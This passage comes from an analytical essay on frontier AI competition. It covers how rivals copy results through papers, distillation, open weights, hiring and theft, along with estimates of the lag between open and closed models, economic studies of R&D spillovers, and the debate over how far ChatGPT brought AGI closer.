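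Evaluators are also fairly cheap. A company has much less reason to copy a practice that delays it by months, or even by the six weeks by which Anthropic put off its next training run. In the comments under Soares's note, one reader doubted that everyone would use safe methods just because they existed. Another replied that companies would use them if they cost nothing extra and had some commercial benefit, and cited the models of Ouyang and colleagues as a promising sign. RLHF did spread widely, and its usefulness in products must have helped. But RLHF is an awkward example for the race to the top, because if rivals copy safety methods for their usefulness, the ones they copy most readily are also the ones most likely to speed them up.

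Mowshowitz objects that leading by example also spurs rivals to race for capabilities, and adds that a company could set the same example from second place. Amodei agrees in a footnote that the race to the top still works for a company that is not in the lead, only less powerfully. Anyone defending leading therefore has to show that the additional influence of first place is worth the additional acceleration. As evidence, Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic has sometimes done the right thing when it required a sacrifice, and sometimes not.

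Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry regulate itself at all. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic is winning this race and preparing to sell shares to the public. As well as relying on example, Amodei calls in his November essay for laws that would require audits and limit how fast companies can use AI to improve AI.

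Even if Anthropic brought every American competitor up to its own standards, the risk may still be too high. Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replies that making them that small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement.

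## What rivals can copy, and how long it takes them

How much a deployment helps a rival depends partly on how quickly the rival can copy the result. Rivals can read papers, use a product, train on its outputs, study released weights, hire people who worked on the result, or steal it. Only some of these methods depend on deployment, since a departing employee or a thief can take results that nobody has deployed.

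### Papers and the copies of GPT-3

A paper can reveal more about a technique than a product does. OpenAI's May 2020 paper on GPT-3 described the network's structure, the mix of training text and many of the training settings, though OpenAI did not release the weights. Ben Cottier's case studies, which the research group Rethink Priorities published in 2022, trace how other developers followed.

DeepMind was the quickest. It finished training Gopher, a larger and generally better model, about seven months after the GPT-3 paper, but did not announce it until December 2021, so the lag looked like 19 months to the public. Meta set out to reproduce GPT-3 and took almost two years. Its copy, OPT-175B, came out in May 2022 with the same number of parameters as the original.

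Meta also published the log of its training run, which includes details the GPT-3 paper left out. Over two months, hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts, and the engineers had to replace more than 100 machines. Although they knew OpenAI's settings, they had to work out how to rescue an unstable run by changing the settings by hand and trying again.

### What outsiders could see of o1

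OpenAI announced its o1 model in September 2024. Unlike OpenAI's earlier models, o1 wrote out a long chain of reasoning before it answered. OpenAI said it had trained o1 with reinforcement learning, and it published graphs of test scores rising with more training and with more time spent reasoning. It did not publish the algorithm, the data or the way it calculated rewards. Users saw only a summary of the reasoning, partly because OpenAI wanted to protect its competitive advantage.

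DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months after o1. According to Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* (2025), R1 powered the first consumer chatbot to show its full chain of thought. So rivals could learn from o1 that training a model to reason was effective, but they had to work out the training themselves.

DeepSeek had a head start. In February 2024, seven months before o1, it had published the reinforcement-learning algorithm it later used for R1, in a paper about a mathematics model. It released a preview of R1 ten weeks after o1, and Alibaba and Google released reasoning models before the end of the year. A group starting from nothing could hardly have done that in ten weeks. Several developers were probably already working on the idea, though they may have put more people on it because of o1. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* describes R1 as the work of a laboratory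 that changed direction extremely quickly, and faster than many American companies.

OpenAI said in early 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek training on its models' outputs, a practice called distillation. DeepSeek later denied that R1 had learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. Since OpenAI hid o1's reasoning, distillation can hardly explain all of R1.

A developer can also show rivals how far it has got without revealing its methods. In November 2026 OpenAI published its record of pre-training loss, a measure of how well its base models predict unseen text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that this gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, but thought shared safety measures were more urgent. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz interprets the figures as showing that OpenAI's pre-training hardly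 improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and then improved a great deal. Rivals can infer from this that there are new gains to find in pre-training, but they still have to work out how to achieve them.

### Distillation

Distillation lets a rival skip much of the technique. In 2026 Anthropic published unusually detailed figures on what it believes Chinese developers took from Claude this way. Anthropic competes with these companies and campaigns for tighter limits on them, and several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. But American agencies, including the FBI and the National Security Agency, made a similar accusation against six Chinese developers in September, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude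 sem autorização* (2026).

The number of Claude exchanges that Anthropic attributed to rivals grew quickly. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) counted over 16 million, attributing more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. In June, the company accused Alibaba alone of extracting 28 million responses, according to Ofonagoro's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026). By September, it had attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives 23 million for Moonshot over the same months and 12.1 million for DeepSeek in two weeks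 of July.

Most of this traffic targeted the abilities that set Claude apart, such as programming, using software tools and reasoning through long tasks. Several of the companies wanted Claude's reasoning as well as its answers, because a model learns more from seeing how to work through a problem. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, and used the grades as rewards in its own reinforcement learning. Unlike ordinary distillation, learning from a good grader could in principle make a model better than the grader at the task itself.

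Alibaba also used Claude to build training software and to help with research on model design, according to Infobae. Deployment can therefore help a rival that copies nothing, because its engineers can use the product to speed up their own research.

It is hard to say how much the rivals' models improved. If an average exchange contained 1,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process, Alibaba would have collected 151 billion tokens, about 1 per cent of the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek used to pre-train its V3 model. That is very little data for pre-training but an enormous amount for post-training, since researchers have distilled highly capable models from as few as 1,000 examples.

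Anthropic says Alibaba used the material to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. But according to a list by the research group Epoch AI, the first Qwen 3.5 and 3.6 models were out by the end of March, so exchanges from May to July could have improved only later versions.

Distillers can start copying a new model very quickly. When Anthropic released one during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. Most of the delay in copying a model must therefore come afterwards, in training and testing. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, adds that a distiller needs a minimum amount of compute of its own.

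### Released weights

Weights give a rival the finished model, which it can distil from as much as it likes, but a rival can learn little from them about how the developer chose its data. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, counted 16 notable open releases in a September 2026 report, and that none came with the full account of training data that the usual definition of open source requires. Large models are also hard to run. Moonshot's Kimi K3 weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended set-up uses at least 64 AI chips, so rivals that already have many chips gain the most from open weights.

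A developer in a race may still benefit from releasing its weights. *Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) models a race in which each developer wants the largest possible lead over its best rival, or the smallest possible gap if it is behind. Releasing the weights brings outside help, such as bug fixes and easier recruitment, but rivals can use them too. A developer therefore gains when the release helps its own progress more than its best rival's.

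Developers who are far behind have the most reason to release their models. Suppose the leader is at 100 points and the follower at 70, and either would gain 5 points from outside help by releasing its model. If the follower releases its model and the leader gains 1 point from studying it, the gap shrinks from 30 to 26. If the leader releases its model instead and the follower gains 15 points, the leader's advantage shrinks from 30 to 20.

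Meta's behaviour fits this. It published the weights of Llama 2 on the day it announced the model, took 96 days to publish those of Llama 3.1, and never published those of a later model, Behemoth, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026), which summarises an analysis by the research firm RedMonk. Its next flagship, Muse Spark, was closed. By then Meta had nearly caught up, with Muse Spark scoring 155 on Epoch AI's index against about 158 for the best model of the time. Meta could equally have made the change for money, since a company can charge more for a model that nobody else can run. Chinese developers also seem to be keeping their best models closed more often, according to Anthropic.

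### People and theft

Researchers who change jobs carry the knowledge that papers leave out. Anthropic's founders, including the first author of the GPT-3 paper, left OpenAI in late 2020 and early 2021. By the end of 2021, Anthropic was publishing experiments on language models with up to 52 billion parameters. California law makes such moves easy by voiding nearly all agreements not to work for a competitor, although employees still may not take documents.

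Fewer people move from American companies to Chinese ones. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, cites research that followed 100 AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019. In 2025, 87 of them were still at American institutions. She acknowledges prominent returnees, such as Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, and Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, but sees no general brain drain. This is good evidence against the worry that China will end up with most of the talent, but weaker evidence about copying, because one person who ran an important training project may know more that is worth copying than dozens of others.

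Publicly known cases of theft mostly involve documents. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with taking more than 500 confidential files, many of them about the company's AI chips and data centres. The New York Times reported the same year that a hacker had got into an online forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their work, but not into the systems where the company builds its models. A thief with this kind of information would still have to build something with it. Stolen model weights would be far more useful immediately, because the thief would have a working model. The thief would still lack the knowledge to train its successor.

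### The skill to copy

The philosopher Michael Polanyi used the term tacit knowledge for what people know but cannot fully put into words. The sociologist Harry Collins found an example in 1974, when he studied British laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of laser. No laboratory managed it from written sources alone, and all those that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one. Training a large model also takes a good deal of tacit knowledge, such as which warning signs in a run an engineer can safely ignore.

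In 1990, Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal defined absorptive capacity as a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, assimilate it and put it to commercial use. This ability depends on what the firm already knows, and the firm builds it largely by doing its own research. DeepSeek could use the news about o1 because it already had people who knew reinforcement learning. A company without such people would have had to hire or train them first. Headcount matters less, since DeepSeek's was only a twentieth of Anthropic's at the end of 2025, according to Qian.

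The skill that lets the strongest rivals copy a result quickly also helps them discover it themselves, which limits how much they gain from a deployment. Suppose a strong rival could copy a result in three months but would have found it on its own in four. Deployment saves it one month. A middling rival might need six months to copy the result and fifteen to find it, so it would save nine. A weak rival could do neither. The companies that gain most may therefore be those that can copy a result but would not have found it first.

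Distillation reduces the skill a rival needs, but the rival still needs a decent base model and has to know how to train it. According to Interconnects, Kimi K3 took much more than that, including skilful work by Moonshot on data, algorithms, network structure and tools that were already known in the field.

### How far behind the followers are

Most measurements of the lag compare open-weight models with closed ones. This is a rough stand-in for the lag between Chinese and American developers, because most of the best open-weight models are Chinese. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first equaled or beat each major open-weight model's score to when the open-weight model's weights became public. By this method, R1 was 130 days behind when it came out, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the best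 American open-weight model, was 175 days behind.

Epoch AI averages the lag over time, using an index that combines many tests. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on LessWrong, separates nine tests with public questions from eight with private ones. Mozilla compares the length of tasks that models can complete half the time. Amodei gives a figure for Chinese developers in general, without tying it to a particular test.

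| Estimate | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model | 64 days at release; 93 days on 3 December 2026 |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8 to 10 months |
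| Amodei, November 2026 | Chinese and American developers | Rarely more than 6 to 12 months |

These estimates conflict less than they seem to. A follower's lag is shortest on the day it releases a model, then grows by a day every day until its next release. If a follower is always two months behind at release and releases a model every three months, its lag averages three and a half months. That average is close to Epoch AI's figure, and the two-month lag at release is close to Raschka's figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

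The choice of test makes a larger difference. Developers can train models on questions similar to those in public tests, deliberately or not, so private tests probably measure general ability better. The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI puts Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 at about 152, with a plausible range from 148 to 159. That range includes the central scores of both GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

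Raschka notes that developers may also have reached these scores earlier with private models, as DeepMind did with Gopher. The true lag would be longer than the measured one if the leaders did this, and shorter if the followers did.

The lag shows no steady trend. In an earlier comparison, Epoch AI put the average at three months. The LessWrong post finds that the gap was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025, but by Raschka's measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was half as far behind at release as R1 was. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that the lag of Chinese models might grow to nine months, as American companies made distillation harder and the United States restricted chip rentals in other Asian countries.

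### Did they copy?

A short lag does not show that a rival copied anything, because a rival catches up when it has copied the result or found it independently, whichever happens sooner. Suppose a rival catches up four months after deployment. If it copied a result that would have taken it a year to find, deployment saved it eight months. If it was already four months from finding the result itself, deployment saved it nothing.

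The best evidence that a rival worked independently is a dated record from before the deployment, such as DeepSeek's February 2024 algorithm. Such a record can show that the rival had part of the solution, but not when it would have found the rest.

Evidence of copying is harder to interpret. A model that repeats another model's odd phrases, or gives the other model's name as its own, was probably trained on some of that model's outputs. But people post chatbots' answers all over the web, so this can happen without deliberate distillation. Anthropic's traffic records are better evidence of distillation, but they do not show what the rivals' models would have been like without it.

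Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about an eleventh of the compute that OpenAI used for GPT-5, though it marks its figure for GPT-5 as speculative. It scores the two models within two points of each other, and Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5. Amodei told ChinaTalk in 2025 that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls about fourfold a year, which would account for a factor of about two over that time. Either distillation or better algorithms at Moonshot could explain much of the rest.

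A more direct test is to see what happens when one channel closes. Anthropic says Chinese developers have kept close through talent, gaps in the export controls on chips, and distillation. It thinks the United States and its allies could secure a 12-to-24-month lead by dealing with the last two. If so, the lag should grow noticeably now that distillation is harder. But chips became scarcer at about the same time. The Chinese developer Zhipu has reportedly delayed releases because it has fewer advanced chips, and DeepSeek is reportedly struggling because American companies hide their models' reasoning. A growing lag would therefore not show whether chips or distillation mattered more, unless some developers lost access to American models but kept their chips.

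Restricted releases could help show how much Chinese developers depend on access to the models they are trying to match. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its model Mythos Preview only to selected partners. If Chinese developers take much longer to match such models than those on general sale, they probably depend heavily on access. If the lag is about the same, they are probably doing most of the work themselves or getting the results in some other way.

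### When it pays to keep quiet

Developers can respond to copying by revealing less. In *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, Kim and Poggi (2025) work out when a firm gains by hiding a breakthrough it makes partway through a race. In their model, two firms compete to finish a product, and the winner takes the whole prize. Each can build the product with an old technology or look for a new one that would let it finish sooner. A firm finishes the product at random, at an average rate of *λ*<sub>L</sub> a month with the old technology and *λ*<sub>H</sub> with the new one. A firm that devotes all its effort to research discovers the new technology at rate *μ*. The average waiting times are therefore 1/*λ*<sub>L</sub>, 1/*λ*<sub>H</sub> and 1/*μ* months. Kim and Poggi assume that finding and then using the new technology is faster on average than using the old one.

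For example, suppose that finishing takes 24 months on average with the old technology and 6 with the new one, and that discovering the new one takes 12. Firm A makes the discovery, and firm B hears of it. If B keeps looking, it has a one in three chance of making the discovery before A finishes, and then an even chance of winning, so it wins about 17 per cent of the time. If it gives up the search and hurries ahead with the old technology, it wins 20 per cent of the time. B therefore does better to switch, which Kim and Poggi call the fall-back strategy. When firms can see each other's progress and cannot patent the technology, both follow this strategy if

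*λ*\* = *μλ*<sub>H</sub>(1/*λ*<sub>L</sub> − 1/*μ* − 1/*λ*<sub>H</sub>)

lies between *λ*<sub>L</sub> and *λ*<sub>H</sub>. In the example it is 1/12, which lies between 1/24 and 1/6. If *λ*\* is higher, a firm keeps looking for the new technology whatever its rival has found. If it is lower, neither firm looks for it at all.

If A hides the discovery, B does not know that it should switch. As long as B keeps searching, A's chance of winning is 83 per cent instead of 80. But if A can patent the technology, it can also sell B a licence. The race then ends sooner, which saves both firms money, and A can charge B for its better chance of winning. However, B then knows about the discovery and could refuse the licence and hurry ahead with the old technology, so A cannot charge as much.

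Let Π be the prize and *c* each firm's monthly costs. Suppose B would keep searching if A kept its discovery secret, and that both firms could use the technology if B found it too. A then expects 0.8Π − 1.2*c* from licensing and (5/6)Π − 5*c* from secrecy, so it prefers secrecy when the prize is worth more than 114 months of one firm's costs. Similarly, Kim and Poggi's general result is that firms conceal discoveries when the prize is very large and the law protects a firm that was already using a discovery in secret when someone else patented it. When the prize is medium-sized or the protection is weak, firms disclose and license, and innovation is faster.

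Many AI developers think the prize is enormous, and they protect their training methods mainly by secrecy, so going by the model, they will probably conceal a lot. But selling a product differs somewhat from both of A's choices. The rival learns that the developer has something new, as it would from a patent, but pays no licence fee. The developer also earns money from customers before the race is over, which cannot happen in the model. That income is a strong reason to deploy a result while keeping the technique secret.

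Developers have begun to disclose less about their work. In its March 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI left out the model's size, hardware, training data and training method, citing competition and safety. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun to delay some generative AI papers by six months. A Stanford-led team that grades AI developers on transparency gave them an average of 58 points out of 100 in 2024 and about 40 in 2025, although it had also changed some of its criteria.

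## How much one result adds to the whole field

When several rivals each copy part of a result, their combined gains can exceed those of the developer that found it. One month of research at one developer can therefore produce a total of more than a month of progress across the field. A large total does not necessarily mean that the first dangerous AI will arrive any sooner.

### Counting lab-months

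A lab-month is the progress that one developer makes in a month at its usual pace. Suppose a developer finds a result that puts it two months ahead of where it would otherwise have been, and three rivals copy the result after deployment. Each rival can use only half of it, perhaps because its models have a different structure, so it gains one month. The field gains 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 5 lab-months, which is 2.5 times the first developer's gain.

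In general, if there are *n* rivals and rival *i* absorbs a share *a*<sub>i</sub> of the result's value, the multiple is

1 + *a*<sub>1</sub> + *a*<sub>2</sub> + … + *a*<sub>n</sub>.

The multiple does not depend on the size of the result. It is above 1 whenever anyone copies any part of the result, so it is more useful to know how far above 1 it rises and for how long.

The gain to the field is temporary, because copying the result puts a rival ahead of where it would otherwise have been only until it would have found the result itself. Suppose the three rivals each need two months to copy the result, and would have found it on their own in months 3, 6 and 18.

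| Months after deployment | Rivals ahead of where they would have been | Lab-months gained, with the finder's two | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | None | 2 | 1 |
| 2 to 3 | Three | 5 | 2.5 |
| 3 to 6 | Two | 4 | 2 |
| 6 to 18 | One | 3 | 1.5 |
| After 18 | None | 2 | 1 |

Over the first 18 months the multiple averages about 1.6, but this overstates the effect, because without the deployment the rivals could have copied from one another. If the fastest rival had found the result in month 3 and deployed it at once, the other two would have had it by month 5. The multiple would then return to 1, and its 18-month average would be about 1.2. So how much a deployment adds to the whole field depends mostly on how soon the fastest rival would have found the result independently, as long as that rival would have deployed it too. Anthropic's unreleased Claude of 2022 fits this pattern, because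 ChatGPT came only about three months later.

Mathur reports Amodei's remark that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, which suggests that such head starts among them are usually short. But a company that is three months behind overall may still be a year away from a particular result.

Some of the gain remains after the head start ends, because rivals that copied the result spent the time they would have needed to find it on other work. How much this adds depends on what that work was. If all three rivals turn to the same next problem, they partly repeat each other's work. If half of each rival's extra month duplicates what another developer is doing, their three lab-months contain only 1.5 months of new work, and the peak multiple falls from 2.5 to 1.75. But copying also ends some duplication, since developers that already have a result no longer need to look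 for it.

### Why the first arrival may not move

Copying that helps only the labs behind the leader doesn't change when a capability first appears, however many labs it helps. For example, three rivals could each save a month, for a total of three lab-months, and all still finish after the leader.

With more than two developers, the rule is that the first arrival comes in the month

min (*t*<sub>i</sub> − *s*<sub>i</sub>),

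where *t*<sub>i</sub> is the month in which developer *i* would have arrived without the deployment, *s*<sub>i</sub> is the time the deployment saves it, and min picks out the smallest value. A rival's saving affects the date only if it carries the rival past the leader, and only by the amount by which it passes.

The date can also move if the leader uses the rivals' later findings. If each of the three rivals spends its extra month on new research, and the leader can use a tenth of what each finds, the leader gains 0.3 months, or about nine days. This happens to some extent. DeepSeek published its methods, and Amodei credited it with important innovations. But a rival that keeps its findings secret and stays behind doesn't move the date, however much it copied.

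Time saved or lost on one part of AI research also changes the date of the final result by a smaller amount. The forecaster Eli Lifland and his colleagues modelled Anthropic's six-week postponement of its next pre-training run. Lifland reports a median delay to dangerous capabilities of only two to three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. The rest of Anthropic's research continued, so the company lost far less than six weeks of progress. A technique that saves a rival six weeks of pre-training might likewise speed up its progress by only a few days.

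### What economists have measured

Economists have long studied a similar question, measured in money rather than months. They compare the private return to research and development (R&D), which is what the firm that pays for it gets back, with the social return, which is what everyone gets. Other firms learn from the research and become more productive, which raises the social return relative to the private one. But competitors may also lose customers to the firm's improved product, which economists call business stealing, and this has the opposite effect.

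It is hard to tell these apart, because firms that sell similar products tend to use similar technology. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, separated them by measuring two kinds of closeness between American firms. For technology, they looked at how each firm's patents divide among hundreds of technical fields. If **T**<sub>i</sub> is the list of firm *i*'s shares, the closeness of firms *i* and *j* is

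**T**<sub>i</sub> · **T**<sub>j</sub> / (|**T**<sub>i</sub>| |**T**<sub>j</sub>|).

The closeness of two firms equals 1 when they divide their patents among fields in the same proportions and 0 when they have no field in common. A firm with half its patents in chips and half in software has a closeness of 0.71 to a firm with all its patents in software. For each firm, the economists added up the accumulated R&D of all the others, weighted by closeness, to roughly estimate the pool of knowledge it could learn from. They built a second pool the same way, but based closeness on the industries in which firms sell. A firm should do better when the first pool grows and worse when the second does.

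A boom in some technology could raise every firm's research and productivity together, which would look like firms learning from each other even if they weren't. Bloom and his co-authors therefore used changes in federal and state tax incentives, which make research cheaper for some firms than for others. They found that learning clearly outweighs business stealing, and that the social return to research is at least twice the private return.

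Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019), in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, repeated the exercise with 1,985 firms instead of 705 and data up to 2015. They estimated a social return of 58 per cent and a private return of 14 per cent, a ratio of about four. Another $100 of R&D adds roughly $58 a year to the output of all firms together, but only $14 to the output of the firm that paid for it. Spillovers were about as large in the 2010s as in the mid-1980s, with a temporary rise during the digital boom of 1995 to 2004. In an earlier version of the study, *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, the ratio rose from three to four.

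The figure of four can't be applied directly to AI. The firms in these studies hold patents, which describe inventions publicly, whereas AI developers protect their training methods mostly by secrecy. That should make AI spillovers smaller. But Bloom and colleagues found that small firms produce lower social returns because they work in technical niches, where fewer others can use what they find. Frontier AI developers all work on much the same problems, which should make spillovers larger. They also compete for the same customers, so business stealing should be strong as well. A rival may learn from a new product but also lose revenue to it, which leaves the rival with less to spend on research.

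Firms may also have paid for part of the measured spillover. *Measuring the Private and Social Returns to R&D* (Arqué-Castells and Spulber, 2022) added data on voluntary technology transfers between American firms, such as licences, and found a smaller gap between social and private returns. This correction probably matters less for frontier AI, where developers seldom offer to license their best training methods to a direct competitor.

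Research that everyone can read spreads furthest. *The Effects of U.S. Public R&D on Global Growth* (De Souza, Fieldhouse and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the worldwide return to American non-defence public research is about twice the return within the United States. The response abroad is concentrated in countries outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. The researchers think this response comes partly from openly available science and partly from less advanced countries skipping older technology. This evidence is much more relevant to publishing research than to deploying it.

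Studies of individual firms have trouble accounting for duplicated work and for research that uses up the easy discoveries. Jones and Summers (2020), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, calculate the return for the economy as a whole instead of tracing each effect separately, so their total already includes imitation, business stealing and the added difficulty of later research. Their estimate is an average over all innovation, so we can't use it to isolate the effect of one result.

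Economists count additional output as a benefit, so they treat a high social return as an argument for more research. Lucking and colleagues would see too much research, an "arms race", only if business stealing outweighed learning. Someone who thinks that faster AI progress is dangerous could accept all of their figures and still conclude that there is too much research, because that person would count the learning as a harm.

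### The dispute over ChatGPT

Copying mostly helps followers, but new investment can also speed up the leader, and then the first arrival comes sooner. In early 2023, Christiano and Oliver Habryka tried to estimate this effect for ChatGPT in the comments under Christiano's defence of RLHF. Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, was the critic who doubted that others would soon have developed the method.

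Habryka first guessed that ChatGPT alone had advanced AI capabilities as much as about $10 billion of investment would have. He said it had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's value, and he attributed at least half of its impact to RLHF. Christiano found the $10 billion figure totally unreasonable. He doubted that ChatGPT's reception had raised OpenAI's valuation by that much, let alone investment in the company, and he thought OpenAI's other products accounted for much of its value.

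They had different totals in mind. Habryka was thinking of all investment in AI in 2023, including internal spending by Google, Microsoft and others, which he guessed at $200 billion to $500 billion. He guessed that this total varies by about half from year to year, depending on market conditions and on which products succeed, and that products account for about half of that variation, or $50 billion to $125 billion. ChatGPT would have to account for 8 to 20 per cent of the products' share to be responsible for $10 billion, which seemed plausible for the most successful AI product of its time.

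Once he saw how broad the total was, Christiano said he would probably agree that ChatGPT had raised investment by 2 to 5 per cent. He guessed that such an increase could bring AGI one to two weeks closer, or less than one week if it lasted only a year. He estimated that the release as a whole brought AGI one to four weeks closer.

His conversion from money to time roughly matches a simple calculation. Suppose the speed of progress rises with the square root of investment. A 4 per cent increase in investment then makes progress about 2 per cent faster, which over a year gains 2 per cent of a year, or roughly one week. If the increase lasts two years, the gain is roughly two weeks.

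The total itself is doubtful. Another commenter calculated that if four large companies each invested $50 billion, with $300,000 per person for salary and $600,000 for equipment, each would need about 55,000 people for AI. Their entire workforces numbered roughly 100,000 to 200,000. The commenter guessed that the major companies were investing nearer $50 billion between them, in which case $10 billion would be an increase of 20 per cent. But if the total was smaller, ChatGPT's contribution was probably smaller too, because Habryka had checked his figure against the larger total.

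Habryka estimated the speed-up at 8 to 16 weeks. Most of the difference from Christiano's estimate of one to two weeks comes from the weight Habryka gave to the investment ChatGPT attracted. He thought a good part of it would go directly towards AGI, making it three to five times as harmful as average AI investment. Multiplying Christiano's estimate by three to five gives three to ten weeks. The rest must come from the other factors Habryka mentioned, chiefly a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race and the possibility that some investment attracts more. He acknowledged that the multiplier was uncertain. He had previously guessed that a dollar spent on AI applications hastens AGI a tenth as much as a dollar spent on research aimed at AGI.

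Christiano and Habryka also disagreed about how much of the money would have come anyway. Christiano suggested asking how much investment ChatGPT had brought forward, and by how long. He thought GPT-4, which came out three and a half months after ChatGPT, would probably have made people take notice anyway. If ChatGPT raised investment by $10 billion a year, and GPT-4 would otherwise have had the same effect, then the total extra spending by any date after GPT-4's release is 10 × 3.5/12, or about $2.9 billion. That is about 70 per cent less than a full year's increase. The calculation assumes that GPT-4 would have caused as much excitement without ChatGPT, which is far from certain. Christiano himself attributed part of ChatGPT's success to how easy it was for ordinary people to use. He traced much of the disagreement to temperament, saying that he tends to give more weight to fundamentals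 while Habryka sees events as more dependent on chance.

Christiano also objected that Habryka's way of assigning credit would explain far more than 100 per cent of the variation in AI investment. If ChatGPT should get credit for $10 billion, he argued, then so should the invention of the transformer (the network structure behind modern language models), the existence of OpenAI, Microsoft's willingness to fund it and many other things.

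He later acknowledged that this objection was weaker than it looked. When causes are independent, some push investment up and others push it down, so the squares of their effects add up rather than the effects themselves. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, 100 causes of $10 billion each could account for the variation, since 100 × 10² = 100². The total credit can also exceed 100 per cent when several causes are all necessary. ChatGPT needed both the transformer and OpenAI, so removing either would have removed the whole effect. The total is less than 100 per cent when causes are substitutes. If two companies would each have launched a chatbot that set off the same boom, removing one changes very little. So the objection about adding up leads back to the question of whether someone else would have done much the same thing.

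RLHF's share of the effect is less certain still. If it was half, as Habryka thought, his figures imply that RLHF brought AGI four to eight weeks closer through ChatGPT. Christiano believed that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it on good example dialogues instead. One user who had tried to get interesting conversations out of an earlier OpenAI model, with little success, found ChatGPT clearly better on the day it came out. This counts somewhat against Christiano's view, but OpenAI had improved more than one thing between the two models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of RLHF.

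Christiano later guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a per cent between 2017 and 2020, and so brought powerful AI perhaps a few days closer. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3 per cent of four years is a little over four days.

Habryka was at least as worried about the number of companies as about the date. He thought Google and Microsoft were much less careful than the existing AI laboratories, and expected regulation to be harder once both were fully committed. Another commenter thought that large companies might welcome rules that burden smaller competitors. More companies would also raise the multiple for every later result. If each rival absorbs half of a result, the multiple is 2.5 with three rivals and 4 with six.

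### What has happened since

Habryka raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half when he saw UBS's figure of 100 million monthly users. The figure shows that ChatGPT was more popular than he had expected, but it is much weaker evidence about how popular the next chatbot would have been in its place.

Investment has since grown far beyond the $10 billion in dispute. Anthropic alone raised $81 billion in November 2026 in the largest initial share sale on record, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. This makes it hard to argue that the excitement of early 2023 was a passing fashion. But Habryka could say that ChatGPT started the boom, and Christiano could say that such a boom was coming regardless of which product came first.

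A large difference in dollars can amount to a small difference in time. Suppose that AI investment doubles every year, and that ChatGPT made it reach each level one month earlier. Investment is then about 6 per cent higher at every later date. That adds $12 billion when the total would have been $200 billion and $120 billion when it would have been $2 trillion, but the time gained is one month in both cases.

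The budgets that Google, Microsoft and the large investors drew up before the end of November 2022 would be better evidence. If those already included steep increases, ChatGPT changed less than it seemed to. Without such records, both estimates are little more than informed guesses. The arrival of AGI would not settle the question, because nobody could observe when it would have arrived without ChatGPT.

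A week might matter more now than it did in 2018. Christiano wrote that bringing a ChatGPT-style awakening forward by a week did no great harm, partly because people were doing so little each week in 2018 to reduce the risks from AI. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview from November, he says he now thinks there is a one in three chance, if nothing slows down, of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year. He argues that developers should pause further progress on algorithms until they can secure their model weights and research secrets. He recently joined OpenAI's board, but was speaking for himself. If superintelligence did arrive by November 2027, five years after ChatGPT, his estimate of one to four weeks would be about 0.4 to 1.5 per cent of those five years, and Habryka's 8 to 16 weeks would be 3 to 6 per cent.

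## Whether research pays for itself in further research

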